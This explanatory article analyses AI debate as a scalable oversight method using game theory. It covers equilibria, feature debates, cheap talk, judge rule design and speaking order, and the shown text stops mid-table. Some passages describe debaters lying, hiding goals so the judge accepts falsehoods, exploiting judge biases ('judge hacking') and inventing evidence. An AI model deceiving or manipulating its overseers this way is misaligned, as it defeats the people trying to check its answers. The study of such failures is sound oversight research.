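# Game-theoretic models of AI debate with sequential moves, private utilities and unknown turn order

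## Debate as a game: the basic ideas

AI debate is a method for getting reliable answers from AI systems that know more than the person asking. Two or more systems, called debaters, argue for rival answers before a judge, a human or weaker AI model that cannot check the answers alone. The judge picks a winner, and the rules of the debate, called its protocol, determine how that verdict is rewarded. Whether the debate reveals the truth depends on what the debaters gain from honesty and from lying. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, is well suited to studying these incentives.

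Researchers call the underlying problem scalable oversight. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) ask whether an overseer with limited resources can evaluate and steer a more capable system. Much of AI's recent progress came from tasks whose results a program can check, such as numerical answers, formal proofs and code with automated tests. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) points out that these checks capture less of what matters as tasks grow more complex, and that many tasks have no precise description. A human then has to judge the results, and may not know enough to judge them well.

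### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, is the historical starting point for this work. It sorts tasks by how well a human can perform or judge them. Humans can demonstrate some tasks, which a system can then learn by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a human to perform but easy to judge. For example, someone who could never steer a simulated robot through a backflip can still tell a good backflip from a bad one. In the hardest tasks, even a fully explained answer may hide a flaw too subtle for the human judge to notice. Another system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, as might any criticism of that criticism, and debate turns this regress into a contest between systems.

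Two debaters see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The reward is zero-sum, so one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each maximises its probability of winning.

Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. One debater, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind, and resigns. The debaters follow a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments instead of listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali. Irving and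 colleagues argue that if both debaters are strong, that line is evidence about the whole tree. They compare debate to Go, where a novice cannot assess a master's opening move but can watch two masters play on from it and count the score.

All of this depends on the paper's claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question. If it is, they also hope that in equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that training can find such an equilibrium and stay near it, and that debaters trained this way are about as capable as unrestricted systems. They note that training might not stay near the equilibrium, because two honest debaters who never encounter lies might forget how to expose them. One of them could then return to lying and win for a while.

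The theoretical support for debate is an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. In the analogy, a fast algorithm, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question, replaces the human judge. Alone, this judge can answer only easy questions (the class P). If a powerful system gives it an answer with supporting evidence, it can settle any question whose evidence it can check quickly (NP). Suppose that Alice makes a statement x about a question q, and Bob replies with y. Alice wins with best play if there is an x such that the judge H accepts for every y, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", which appears to widen the range of questions the judge can settle. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, that range reaches PSPACE, the problems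 a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Irving and colleagues prove that every such problem has a fast judge with which optimal play gives the right answer.

Suppose Alice and Bob debate how many primes there are up to about a million. Alice claims a total and a subtotal for the lower half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob points to that half. Alice must then split that count in the same way. After about twenty halvings, they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to test whether it is prime. Alice therefore loses to a competent opponent if her total is false, even though the judge never counts the primes.

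The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computation and play optimally, and that the judge makes no mistakes. The 2018 paper presents the result only as an analogy. Human judges bring prior beliefs and biases, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls it judge hacking when advanced systems learn to exploit these.

The paper reports only one experiment, a modest one in which Irving and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then took turns revealing pixels to the classifier, three each, with one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest side won 88.9% of these debates. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% without debate to 85.2% with it. In these games the liar had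 to name a false digit in advance. When any mistake by the classifier counted as a win for the liar instead, the honest side won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. In the version with named digits, the honest debater won 87.4% of the time when moving first and 90.4% when moving second. The debaters could choose pixels misleadingly but could not invent them, so in game theory each pixel was a verifiable argument, one that a player can make only if the facts allow it. Most sentences in a real debate are closer to cheap talk, which anyone can produce whether or not it is true, so the experiment tested the central claim under favourable conditions.

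### The parts of a game

In a game, each player assigns every outcome a utility, a number for how much the player values it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains that, on the reading that became standard in the 1950s, a player's utility is whatever its behaviour consistently tends to make more probable. We can therefore say what a debater "wants" without assuming anything about its inner life. A debater's utility may also differ from the reward the protocol gives it, which matters a good deal for AI systems.

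In a debate, the moves are statements, and a game tree shows them in order. Each branching point, or node, belongs to the player whose turn it is, each branch is a possible statement, and each end point is a finished debate with the judge's verdict. A strategy is a complete plan that specifies an action for every point at which the player might have to move, including points that the plan itself makes unreachable. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes the two-player case in these terms. The strategies are computer programs, one debater's payoff is the probability that the judge accepts the claim, and the other's is one minus that probability.

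Players do not always know where they are in the game tree. An information set groups the nodes that a player cannot tell apart. Whether moves are sequential or simultaneous depends on this knowledge much more than on timing. If Bob writes a statement a day after Alice but has not read hers, the two moves are strategically simultaneous. The difference can decide a game. In matching pennies, two players each pick heads or tails, and one of them wins if the coins match. If that player chooses without seeing the other coin, the game is even. In the version in Yildiz's *14.12 Game Theory Lecture Notes*, that player sees the other coin first and wins every time.

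### A two-move debate, solved backwards

The simplest debate worth solving has two moves, and each debater cares only about winning. Alice claims either the true answer or a false one. Bob, who also knows the truth, then agrees or challenges the claim. If Bob agrees, the judge accepts the answer and picks the winner by coin toss. If Bob challenges, the judge sides with him 80% of the time when Alice's claim is false and 30% of the time when it is true. These numbers are invented.

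| Alice's claim | Bob's reply | Alice wins | Bob wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Agrees | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| True | Challenges | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| False | Agrees | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| False | Challenges | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Backward induction starts at the last move. If Alice's claim is true, Bob gets 0.5 for agreeing and 0.3 for challenging, so he agrees. If it is false, he gets 0.5 for agreeing and 0.8 for challenging, so he challenges. Replacing each of Bob's decisions with its result leaves Alice with 0.5 for telling the truth and 0.2 for lying, so she tells the truth and Bob agrees. A debate is truth-promoting when optimal play leads to the true answer, a property that Kovařík and Carey study in general form in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019).

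The central claim from 2018 now has a precise counterpart. Let r be the probability that a challenge to a lie succeeds, and f the probability that a challenge to the truth succeeds. Alice strictly prefers the truth exactly when r is greater than both f and one half. If r drops to 0.4, with f still at 0.3, Bob gains nothing by exposing the lie, and Alice does equally well with either answer. For Alice to prefer the truth, lies must therefore be easier to attack than truths, and attacking a lie must also give Bob a higher expected payoff than going along with it.

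Backward induction makes the strong assumption that every player expects every other to choose rationally at each later node, even at nodes that rational play would never reach. Yildiz illustrates this with a three-turn game in which the player to move can stop or continue. Stopping at the first turn gives both players 1, and stopping at the third gives both 3. But stopping at the second turn gives the second player 4 and the first player 0, so the first player expects the second to stop there and stops immediately. If the first player does continue, the second has seen a move that the theory rules out and must decide whether to keep trusting the theory.

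### Solution concepts

A strategy is dominant if no other strategy does better, whatever the other players do. Honesty is dominant for Alice in the two-move debate. Telling the truth gives her a higher payoff than lying against three of Bob's four possible plans, and the same payoff against the fourth, in which Bob agrees with everything. Few games have a dominant strategy, so most analyses use a weaker criterion.

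In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. "Alice tells the truth, Bob agrees with everything" is a Nash equilibrium. Alice gets 0.5 whether she lies or tells the truth, and Bob can't gain by changing his response to lies because Alice never tells one. But if Bob did hear a lie, he would prefer to challenge it.

Subgame perfect equilibrium removes such cases by requiring best responses from every point of the game onward. Here it leaves only the solution already found, in which Bob agrees with truths and challenges lies. Backward induction always produces a Nash equilibrium, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.12 Economic Applications of Game Theory* (2012) notes, but it rules out many others. The distinction does not affect the outcome of this debate, because Alice tells the truth in every Nash equilibrium. It matters once the debaters' utilities are no longer exact opposites,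 because one debater can then profit from a threat it would not carry out.

Perfect Bayesian equilibrium extends the idea to games in which players know things that others do not. Game theorists represent everything a player knows privately, including its own utility, with one variable called the player's type. Ohio State University's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* gives two conditions. Every action must be optimal given the player's beliefs and the others' strategies, and beliefs must follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, wherever it applies. In a modified version of the two-move debate, Alice has a proof in reserve half the time. She always makes a certain claim when she has the proof, and makes it half the time when she does not. When Bob hears the claim, he should raise the probability that she has a proof from 1/2 to 2/3 and use this to decide whether to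 challenge. This is an equilibrium only if Alice's rate of bluffing is also a best response to Bob's decision.

Bayes' rule does not determine what to believe after a debater makes a statement that had probability zero, so the basic definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any belief. *A Formal Definition of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Extensive Games* shows that in some games it is not clear where the rule applies. This is a problem for modeling debate because unexpected arguments are not rare.

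In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower best-responds to it. The textbook example is a firm that fixes its output before a rival chooses. In debate, the judge can lead by announcing how agreement will count. Suppose the judge replaces the even coin toss with a probability w that Bob wins after agreeing. For any w between 0.3 and 0.8, Alice tells the truth and Bob accepts it. Above 0.8, Bob agrees with anything, so Alice no longer has a reason to be honest. Open Yale Courses' *Backward induction* stresses that the leader's power comes from commitment and from what the follower knows, not from timing itself; many games give no advantage to moving first.

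It is still an open question which equilibrium concept suits AI systems. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* suggests that subgame perfection may be too narrow if AI systems can credibly commit themselves, for instance by revealing some of their code.

### What the simplest model takes for granted

Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, criticises the 2018 paper for mentioning a zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it. This is a little harsh, since the 2018 paper includes a theorem about optimal play, but the theorem assumes the simplest motives and turn-taking rules. Sornwanee's answer-commitment model, in which debaters commit to answers in turn and then present evidence, varies both the motives and the rules.

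One assumption is that two debaters take turns and each sees everything said so far. Irving and colleagues recognised that this could favour whoever speaks first or whoever speaks second. They suggested simultaneous statements, a second debate with the order reversed, or a points handicap like the one that compensates the second player in Go.

The model also assumes that everyone knows the debaters' goal, which is to win. Holland and colleagues instead give a debater a weighted sum of two objectives, the task it is judged on and a hidden one. A small change of this kind can make the two-move debate fail. If Bob gains an extra 0.5 whenever the judge ends up with the false answer, agreeing with a lie is worth 1.0 to him and challenging it only 0.9, so he agrees and the judge accepts the lie. Any bonus above 0.375 has the same effect. Alice is now indifferent between telling the truth and lying,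 so even the slightest preference for a wrong verdict would lead her to lie. A judge who does not know about Bob's bonus would see only that the two debaters agree.

Finally, everyone knows the order of speaking and when the debate ends. Alice is honest because she knows Bob will reply. Suppose instead that she cannot tell whether anyone will reply, and that without a reply a lie wins 70% of the time and the truth 50%. Lying is then the better strategy if the probability of no reply exceeds 60%.

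## When winning and telling the truth coincide

Alice was honest in the two-move debate because of two invented numbers, how often challenges succeed against lies and how often they succeed against truths. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey build a model in which such numbers follow from what the debaters can show and how the judge reacts. They use it to study which questions debaters will answer truthfully and how far from the truth their other answers will be.

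### Measuring the error of a debate

In this model, chance first selects a state of the world, which both debaters see and the judge does not. In the answering phase, the debaters hear a question and each chooses an answer without seeing the other's. In the argumentation phase, they take turns making arguments until the rules end the debate. The judge may then check one thing about the world, such as a fact in a reference book, and divides a zero-sum reward between the debaters. The answer of the debater with the higher reward becomes the outcome, and a coin toss breaks ties. The debate error is the distance between this outcome and the true answer. For a yes-or-no question, it is 0 or 1. For a question about where to eat, it could be the diner's disappointment with the restaurant.

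Kovařík and Carey treat the judge as part of the game's rules, a fixed procedure that turns a transcript into a reward, so the two debaters are the only players.

Separating the two phases makes the game much easier to solve. Once both answers are known, each debater hears everything the other says, and their interests are exactly opposed. The argumentation phase is therefore a zero-sum game of perfect information, which backward induction can solve. All equilibria of such a game give a player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game. The debaters can work out this value for every pair of answers before they choose, so the answering phase reduces to a table of these values. If a coin toss decides who argues first, the table is symmetric between the debaters. If the true answer strictly beats every other answer in the table, both debaters give it in every equilibrium.

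A debate is truth-promoting in the strict sense if its error is zero in every possible world and under every equilibrium. Looser versions allow an error up to a stated size, or average it over the possible worlds. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses a similar standard, under which a protocol succeeds if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. Both standards are demanding because they cover every equilibrium. A debate with one honest and one dishonest equilibrium fails, since nothing guarantees that the debaters will reach the honest one.

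### Feature debates

Kovařík and Carey study a simple case, called a feature debate, to see which questions meet this standard. The world is an endless list of numbers between 0 and 1, called features. A feature might be the brightness of a pixel, or whether a machine part works (1) or not (0). The answer to the question is the value of a function of these features, which also lies between 0 and 1. In each of N rounds, each debater reveals one feature, so the judge learns 2N of them. Debaters never misstate a feature, because the opponent could point out the lie and the judge could verify it.

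After the last round, the judge forms a belief b by averaging the function over all the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighting each world by its prior probability. If the debaters' answers are a₁ and a₂, the first debater's payoff is |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|, which is how much closer a₁ is to b than a₂ is. For example, if b is 0.7 and the answers were 0.6 and 0.2, the debater who said 0.6 gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and the other loses 0.4.

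A debater in this game does best by predicting what the judge will believe. Whether that prediction is also true depends on what the judge believes after hearing optimal arguments. The debater with the higher answer tries to push the judge's belief up, and the other tries to push it down. The final belief can depend on who speaks first, and every answer between the two possible final beliefs is optimal. An optimal answer can therefore be wrong by as much as the distance from the truth to the farther end of that range.

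The debate is truth-promoting if the question depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them, whatever the opponent does, and the judge then calculates the exact answer. With N + 1 relevant features, however, the error can be 1 in the worst world, and for some questions the average error is one half.

One of the paper's examples asks whether several features are all equal to 1. To use invented numbers, suppose a machine has ten parts, each of which works with probability one half, independently of the rest. The question is whether all ten work, and in fact they do. Over four rounds, the debater arguing for "yes" reveals four working parts, while the opponent reveals the colour of the casing and other irrelevant features. Six parts remain unknown, so the judge puts the probability that all ten work at (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. Both debaters foresee this and answer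 1.6%, although the true answer is 100%. The opponent only has to avoid mentioning the parts, because proving "yes" takes ten arguments and the other debater can make only four.

Kovařík and Carey model a judge who mistakenly treats the revealed features as though nobody had selected them strategically. A more suspicious judge would reason that a debater arguing for "no" would have shown a broken part if there were one, and would take the fact that none was shown as strong evidence that all ten work. The debate fails partly because of its length and partly because of how the judge interprets it.

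Another difficult question is whether an odd number of features equal 1. Suppose five features matter, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the debate again has four rounds, so each debater can reveal only four features. The judge's belief stays at one half until all five are known. A debater who answers "one half" can therefore keep it there by revealing none of the five. That answer matches the judge's belief exactly, while the true answer misses it by half. So both debaters answer "one half", which is never true, even though their eight disclosures together would be more than enough to settle the question.

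If the judge expects nearly all features to be 0 in the same question, each newly revealed 1 moves the judge from near certainty in one answer to near certainty in the other. The judge then agrees with whoever spoke last.

Debaters can also stall. Suppose one feature looks like a fatal problem, and another shows that the problem has a fix. Both are so unlikely that the judge gives them no weight in advance. When a dishonest debater reveals the problem, the judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero, and the honest debater must use a turn to reveal the fix. If the fix takes several features to explain, one misleading argument uses up several honest replies, and the debate can end before the honest debater reaches the main question.

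### Questions that tolerate short debates

Some questions can be settled without full disclosure of the facts. Kovařík and Carey show that debate works well when each argument is independent evidence, as when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car. Under Bayes' rule, each argument then multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, whatever else the judge has heard.

Suppose the odds on "yes" start even. Three facts support "yes" and multiply the odds by 8, 4 and 2. Two facts support "no" and divide the odds by 4 and 2. Someone who knew all five facts would reach odds of 64 to 8, a probability of 89%. In a one-round debate, each debater uses its strongest fact, and the judge reaches odds of 8 to 4, or 67%. Two rounds give 80%. In the third round the "no" side has only irrelevant facts left, and the judge arrives at the correct 89%.

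Speaking order makes no difference here, because a debater's strongest arguments are the same whatever the opponent says. Each debate length therefore has a single equilibrium answer. The error depends on the difference between the evidence each side leaves out, so a debate can omit a great deal and still be accurate if the omissions roughly cancel. When debaters lead with their best arguments, later arguments can be no stronger than the last ones heard, so the judge can stop early once the trailing debater could not catch up with arguments of that strength.

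Short debates also end close to the true answer when that answer depends mostly on a few features. In one version of the model, each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, and each feature matters half as much as the one before. If the true answers in any two worlds differ by no more than the weighted difference between the worlds' features, Kovařík and Carey's proof bounds the error at 0.19 after ten rounds and below 0.006 after 55, even though infinitely many features have some influence. Either debater can keep the error within this bound, whatever the other does, by revealing the most important digits first.

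These results cover only part of what people hope debate can do. Kovařík and Carey point out that real debaters make general claims as well as revealing details. One might claim that a brown patch in a picture is a dog's ear, and the other that it is the collar of a white cat. Each claim commits its speaker to further claims, until the two disagree about a single pixel that the judge can check. Feature debates have no such claims, so they may need many more rounds than a real debate. They also exclude threats to the judge, bribery and software bugs, which could make a real debate worse.

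### The objection from cheap talk

Feature debates help the honest side by ruling out false statements about features. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, study competing debaters without that restriction. One debater argues for "yes" and the other for "no". The judge starts with each debater's initial answer and reasoning, then hears their messages. Each debater's utility is the probability that the judge picks its side.

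Let R₀ be the lowest error rate that the judge could achieve from the initial information alone. Suppose the judge chooses the best possible way of responding to the debate, but the debaters settle in whichever equilibrium is worst for the judge. Chen and colleagues prove that the error rate is then exactly R₀, so the debate does not make the judge any more accurate.

The error cannot be higher than R₀, because the judge can ignore the debate. It cannot be lower, because the debaters always have a babbling equilibrium, in which their messages are unrelated to the truth. Such equilibria are a standard feature of cheap talk. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) notes that revealing nothing is always an equilibrium when one informed sender advises one receiver. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) shows that babbling survives with two senders, and that the receiver can always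 ignore one of them and get the same outcome as with a single sender.

Chen and colleagues call this a worst-case result and say it is compatible with experiments in which competitive debate helped the judge, since those debaters may have reached a more informative equilibrium. But a stronger conclusion, which the paper does not draw, follows when both debaters know the right answer. If they can send the same messages whether the truth is "yes" or "no", and care only about the verdict, then under any fixed rule for how the judge responds to messages, they play the same zero-sum game in both cases. A zero-sum game with finitely many messages has one value, so in every equilibrium the judge says "yes" equally often when "yes" is true and when it is false.

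This conclusion may not hold when the debaters know different things. Suppose each debater privately sees a different coin, and the question is whether the coins match. The judge says "yes" if the debaters report the same side. Neither debater can tell which report would help its case, so honest reporting is an equilibrium, and in it the judge is always right. This offers little reassurance about AI debate, where models usually assume that both debaters know the answer and only the judge does not.

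The argument assumes that any debater can send any message without directly lowering their own utility, whatever the facts are, and that the judge's reaction does not depend on those facts. Irving and colleagues rejected this premise when they claimed that lies are harder to tell than to refute. Under the premise, a challenge in the two-move debate would be as likely to succeed against a truth as against a lie, so Alice would never have a strict incentive to be honest, even if the debaters' interests were opposed.

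### Why verifiable arguments escape

If the facts limit what a debater can show, the game depends on which answer is true. Suppose the question is whether a long contract contains a termination clause. The judge cannot read the whole contract but can look up a page. If the clause exists, the "yes" side can give its page number. If it does not, the judge will not find it on any page that side names. A judge who says "yes" only after seeing the clause makes no mistakes. Babbling is not an equilibrium, because a debater who could show the clause would lose by keeping quiet.

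Imperfect checks can still help, as in the two-move debate, where Alice was honest even though the judge sometimes erred. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* finds a similar contrast when misreporting is possible but lowers a sender's payoff. The argument that a rival adds nothing if the receiver ignores them no longer applies, and competition between senders has more effect.

Some experimental results fit this explanation. In several reading-comprehension experiments where the judge could not see the passage, debate did better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer unopposed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that the advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. This suggests that some of the benefit came from the evidence debaters showed the judge, rather than from the judge getting better at checking arguments.

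Chen and colleagues also tested competitive debate on finding mistakes in answers by GPT-4, an older language model. Their score, out of 100, combines the share of mistakes caught with the share of flagged mistakes that were real, giving more weight to the first. Working alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 82.2 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.1. When the two debated competitively, with GPT-4o-mini also acting as judge, the score fell to 24.9. The transcripts contained invented evidence and overconfident claims.

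The babbling result cannot explain a fall this large. A judge who used all the information optimally would never do worse after hearing a debate, because the judge could always ignore it. The debaters must therefore have misled the judge, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real judges are not ideal. The experiment also relied on prompts to make the models compete, so it provides little evidence about debaters trained for many rounds against a competent judge.

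The proposed alternative is a collaborative debate, in which each model tries to supply evidence the other has missed and supports its claims with quotations that a program checks against the source. It scored higher than competitive debate for all six pairs of models, and in repeated runs on four of these pairs the gap ranged from 12 to 37 points. Its theory assumes that both debaters want to inform the judge, but a debate between self-interested systems has to bring that about. The quotation check is more useful against the cheap-talk problem because it works whatever the debaters want.

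### Choosing the judge's rule

Verifiable arguments help only if the judge responds to them sensibly. In the debate about the ten machine parts, every argument was true, but the judge still ended up almost certain of the wrong answer. Suppose the judge had instead announced that anyone who denies that all ten parts work must show a broken one or lose. The "no" side would then win by showing a broken part if there was one, and lose in one round if there wasn't. This rule would reduce the error to zero with the same facts and the same debaters.

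A rule can also make the true answer win on the question about odd and even numbers. The judge could order one debater to reveal three of the five features and the other to reveal the remaining two, and rule against anyone who refuses. A debater with the true answer would comply and win, while one with the false answer would lose whether or not it complied.

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) studies the choice of such rules in general. The judge knows which scenarios are possible, how likely each is, which arguments each debater would have in it, and who ought to win, but not which scenario is real. Before the debate, the judge publicly commits to a rule that sets each side's probability of winning for every pair of arguments. The debaters then simultaneously choose one argument each or say nothing. The judge is thus the leader in a Stackelberg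 game. In the cases that matter most here, a rule's error is the probability that the wrong debater wins.

Heckett and Conitzer distinguish games by what the debaters know about each other. In a common-knowledge game, each debater knows every argument the other could make. In a private-information game, a debater knows its own arguments and whether it is the one that ought to win, but may not know which arguments its opponent has. A debater's type is its set of available arguments. Only the existence of arguments is private. Everyone knows that both debaters want to win, so private utilities are a different problem.

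Giving the right side more arguments never increases the error under common knowledge, but it can when information is private. Suppose each debater has a single move from rock, paper, scissors, and the right side's move always beats the wrong side's. A judge who applies the usual rules of the game makes no errors. Now let the right side choose among all three moves. Its own options no longer reveal which move the opponent has, so it cannot be sure which one to play. Heckett and Conitzer show that no judging rule can then bring the error below one sixth.

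It sometimes also helps to make the debaters randomise their arguments. In one game, a rule that does this has an error of 5%, while every rule that leads to predictable arguments has an error of at least 10%.

### The difficulty of finding a perfect rule

A fast algorithm can calculate the error of a given rule, but finding a good rule is harder. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a rule with zero error exists is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. The result holds both with common knowledge and with private information.

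The proof turns a well-known logic puzzle into a debate. The puzzle asks whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause, such as "x is true or y is false", holds. For each variable, there is a scenario in which the first debater should win and can argue either "true" or "false" for it. For each clause, there is a scenario in which the second debater should win by pointing to a variable whose value makes the clause hold. The first debater can then reply only with values that would not satisfy the clause. A rule with no errors must treat one value of each variable as winning, and those values together solve the puzzle.

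This describes the hardest cases. Many debates may have obvious perfect rules, as the machine-parts question does. A judge may also accept a small error, and Heckett and Conitzer show that rules with a small error are easy to construct when the right side has far more arguments than the wrong one.

### Thirty-two examples against eight

Their running example concerns a politician who wants to know whether past increases in the minimum wage went along with higher or lower productivity. Two economists know all the cases and argue for opposite sides. One has 32 supporting examples and the other has 8, but the politician does not know which is which, and has time to check only four examples from each.

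Both economists can easily find four examples, so the politician learns nothing from seeing four genuine ones from each side. However, the economist with 32 has many more ways to choose four. The politician could announce a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. This has nothing to do with wages, but the economist with more examples is more likely to satisfy it.

Under the random-ranking rule, the judge puts every possible argument by either debater into one random order and publishes it. The debater whose argument ranks higher wins. Each debater's dominant strategy is to play its highest-ranked available argument, which requires no information about its opponent. Every argument available to either debater is equally likely to rank highest, so the probability that the wrong side wins is its share of the available arguments. Heckett and Conitzer prove this for private-information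 games and note that the same bound holds with common knowledge, which is how they model the economists.

These figures are not from the paper but apply the paper's formula to the economists. If the politician asks for one example, the weaker side, which is wrong, has 8 of the 40 available arguments and wins with probability 8/40, or 20%. If the politician asks for four, an argument is a set of four examples. The weaker side can form 70 such sets and the stronger side 35,960, so the weaker side wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.19%.

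| Examples requested | Sets available to the weaker side | Sets available to the stronger side | Wrong side wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 32 | 20% |
| 2 | 28 | 496 | 5.3% |
| 3 | 56 | 4,960 | 1.1% |
| 4 | 70 | 35,960 | 0.19% |

The improvement comes from ranking whole sets. If the politician ranked single examples and compared only the best one in each set, the error would stay at 20% no matter how many examples each economist submitted. If the politician had time to check nine examples from each side, they would need no ranking, because the weaker side has only eight.

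When the economists know each other's examples, a different rule does even better. The judge randomly highlights a small fraction of the possible sets, separately for each economist, and a highlighted set beats an unhighlighted one. For every pair of highlighted sets, a coin toss before the debate decides which one wins, and the judge publishes the results. With the highlighting rate that Heckett and Conitzer choose, the weaker side has on average about 0.3 highlighted sets and the stronger side about 162. If the weaker side has exactly one, the stronger side loses only if that set beats all 162 of its own, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁶². The weaker side occasionally has more, but the overall error is still below 0.0035%, less than a fiftieth of the error under random ranking. To choose the winning set, however, the stronger side must know what its opponent could play.

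The same difference appears more generally. Suppose the right side always has at least m arguments and the wrong side at most n. With common knowledge, the judge can make the error shrink faster than any fixed power of n/m. With private information, random ranking guarantees an error of at most n/(m + n), and Heckett and Conitzer construct a game in which no rule gets below n/(2m). For a ratio of 100 to 1, the error is at most about 1% with random ranking, and at least 0.5% under any rule in that game.

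All of these rules assume that the side with more arguments ought to win. This is true by definition for the politician, because the question is which side has more historical cases, but it may be false for other questions. A worthless remedy can have thousands of genuine testimonials, and random ranking would reward them.

### Keeping to the rule

The rules also depend on the judge's commitment to them. If the debaters expect the judge to abandon the published rule after hearing them, they have no reason to choose their arguments by it. Random ranking has an advantage here because a higher-ranked set is more likely to come from the economist with more sets to choose from, so the politician has no reason to overrule the result afterwards. The size of the rules is a greater obstacle. With 200 historical periods to draw on, the politician's rule amounts to a table of about 65 million rows and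 65 million columns. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to write such rules concisely and when debaters can be expected to respond to them well.

Debaters may not know the rule. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), they do not know how the verifier, which acts as the judge, reaches its verdicts. They see one verdict per round, each on a new case, and have to learn from these what the verifier accepts. A published ranking would be useless if debaters could learn it only this way.

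Heckett and Conitzer treat a debate as one simultaneous choice. A longer exchange fits this form if each debater chooses a complete plan for the whole debate. But the judge hears only what the debaters say, so some rules for rewarding and punishing them are impossible to apply even when everyone knows the rules. Suppose Alice says "left" or "right", and Bob then says either word. Bob might plan always to say "left", or to repeat whatever Alice says. If Alice says "left", both plans produce the same transcript, so the judge cannot reward one and punish the other. It is not known how far the error bounds hold under this restriction.

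## What changes when debaters speak in turn

Suppose two debaters disagree about what an official inquiry found, and each has time to discuss only one of its two volumes. The dishonest debater can misrepresent either volume convincingly, and the honest debater can explain either one correctly. If both discuss the same volume, the judge hears the false claim corrected and the honest debater wins. If they discuss different volumes, nobody answers the false claim, so the judge believes it and the dishonest debater wins.

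If the honest debater speaks first, its opponent picks the other volume and always wins. If the honest debater speaks second, it picks the same volume as its opponent and always wins. If neither hears the other before choosing, the game is matching pennies, in which each side does best to choose at random and the honest debater wins half the time. Speaking order alone moves the judge's accuracy from 0% to 100%, even if the judge, human or AI, has no bias towards the first or last statement.

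### The advantage of speaking second

This is an extreme case of a general fact about zero-sum games. Let u(x, y) be the probability that the honest debater wins when it makes argument x and its opponent makes argument y. The opponent tries to minimize u.

If the honest debater speaks first, the opponent hears x and replies with the y that minimizes u(x, y). The honest debater can therefore guarantee itself L, the maximum over x of the minimum over y of u(x, y). If the honest debater speaks second, it hears y and picks the best x, so the opponent chooses the y that makes this best payoff as low as possible. The honest debater then gets U, the minimum over y of the maximum over x of u(x, y). The value v of the simultaneous game satisfies L ≤ v ≤ U.

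In a simultaneous debate, the honest debater can still use the argument it would have used when speaking first, and an opponent who hasn't heard that argument can do no more harm than one who has, so v is at least L. The same reasoning applied to the opponent shows that v is at most U. In the two-volume debate, L, v and U are 0, 1/2 and 1. Choosing at random does not help the first speaker, because the opponent hears the choice before replying.

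The three numbers are equal when neither debater needs to know what the other has said. Under Heckett and Conitzer's random-ranking rule, for example, each debater has a dominant strategy, so the order doesn't matter. The inequality also depends on the debaters' interests being opposed. When their interests partly overlap, speaking first can be an advantage, as it is for a firm that sets its output before its rival does.

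Drawing the order by lot gives both debaters the same chance of speaking second. In the two-volume debate, the second speaker always wins, so the honest debater wins half the time and the judge learns nothing about the truth from the verdict. Repeating the debate in the reverse order doesn't help, because each debater wins once. The judge could solve the problem by letting the honest debater speak second, but would first have to know which debater is honest.

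Choosing the speaking order at random can help or hurt the honest debater, compared with simultaneous speech. If the inquiry has three volumes and the honest debater must still match its opponent's choice to win, it wins one third of simultaneous debates and half of those with a random speaking order. If it instead wins whenever the two choices differ, it wins two thirds of simultaneous debates and still only half of those with a random order.

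### Five facts and two arguments

The inequality takes the judge's rule as given. But a judge who knows the speaking order can choose a rule to suit it, and *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) shows that speaking in turn can then be the most accurate format.

In the model, five facts bear on a decision between two options. Each fact supports either side with probability one half, independently of the others, which gives 32 equally likely cases. The right decision is the one that most of the facts support. Both debaters know all five facts, but each can cite only those that support its own side. The judge has time for two arguments in total and decides beforehand which combinations of arguments will win.

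| Format | Fewest possible errors in 32 cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| One debater makes both arguments | 4 | 12.5% |
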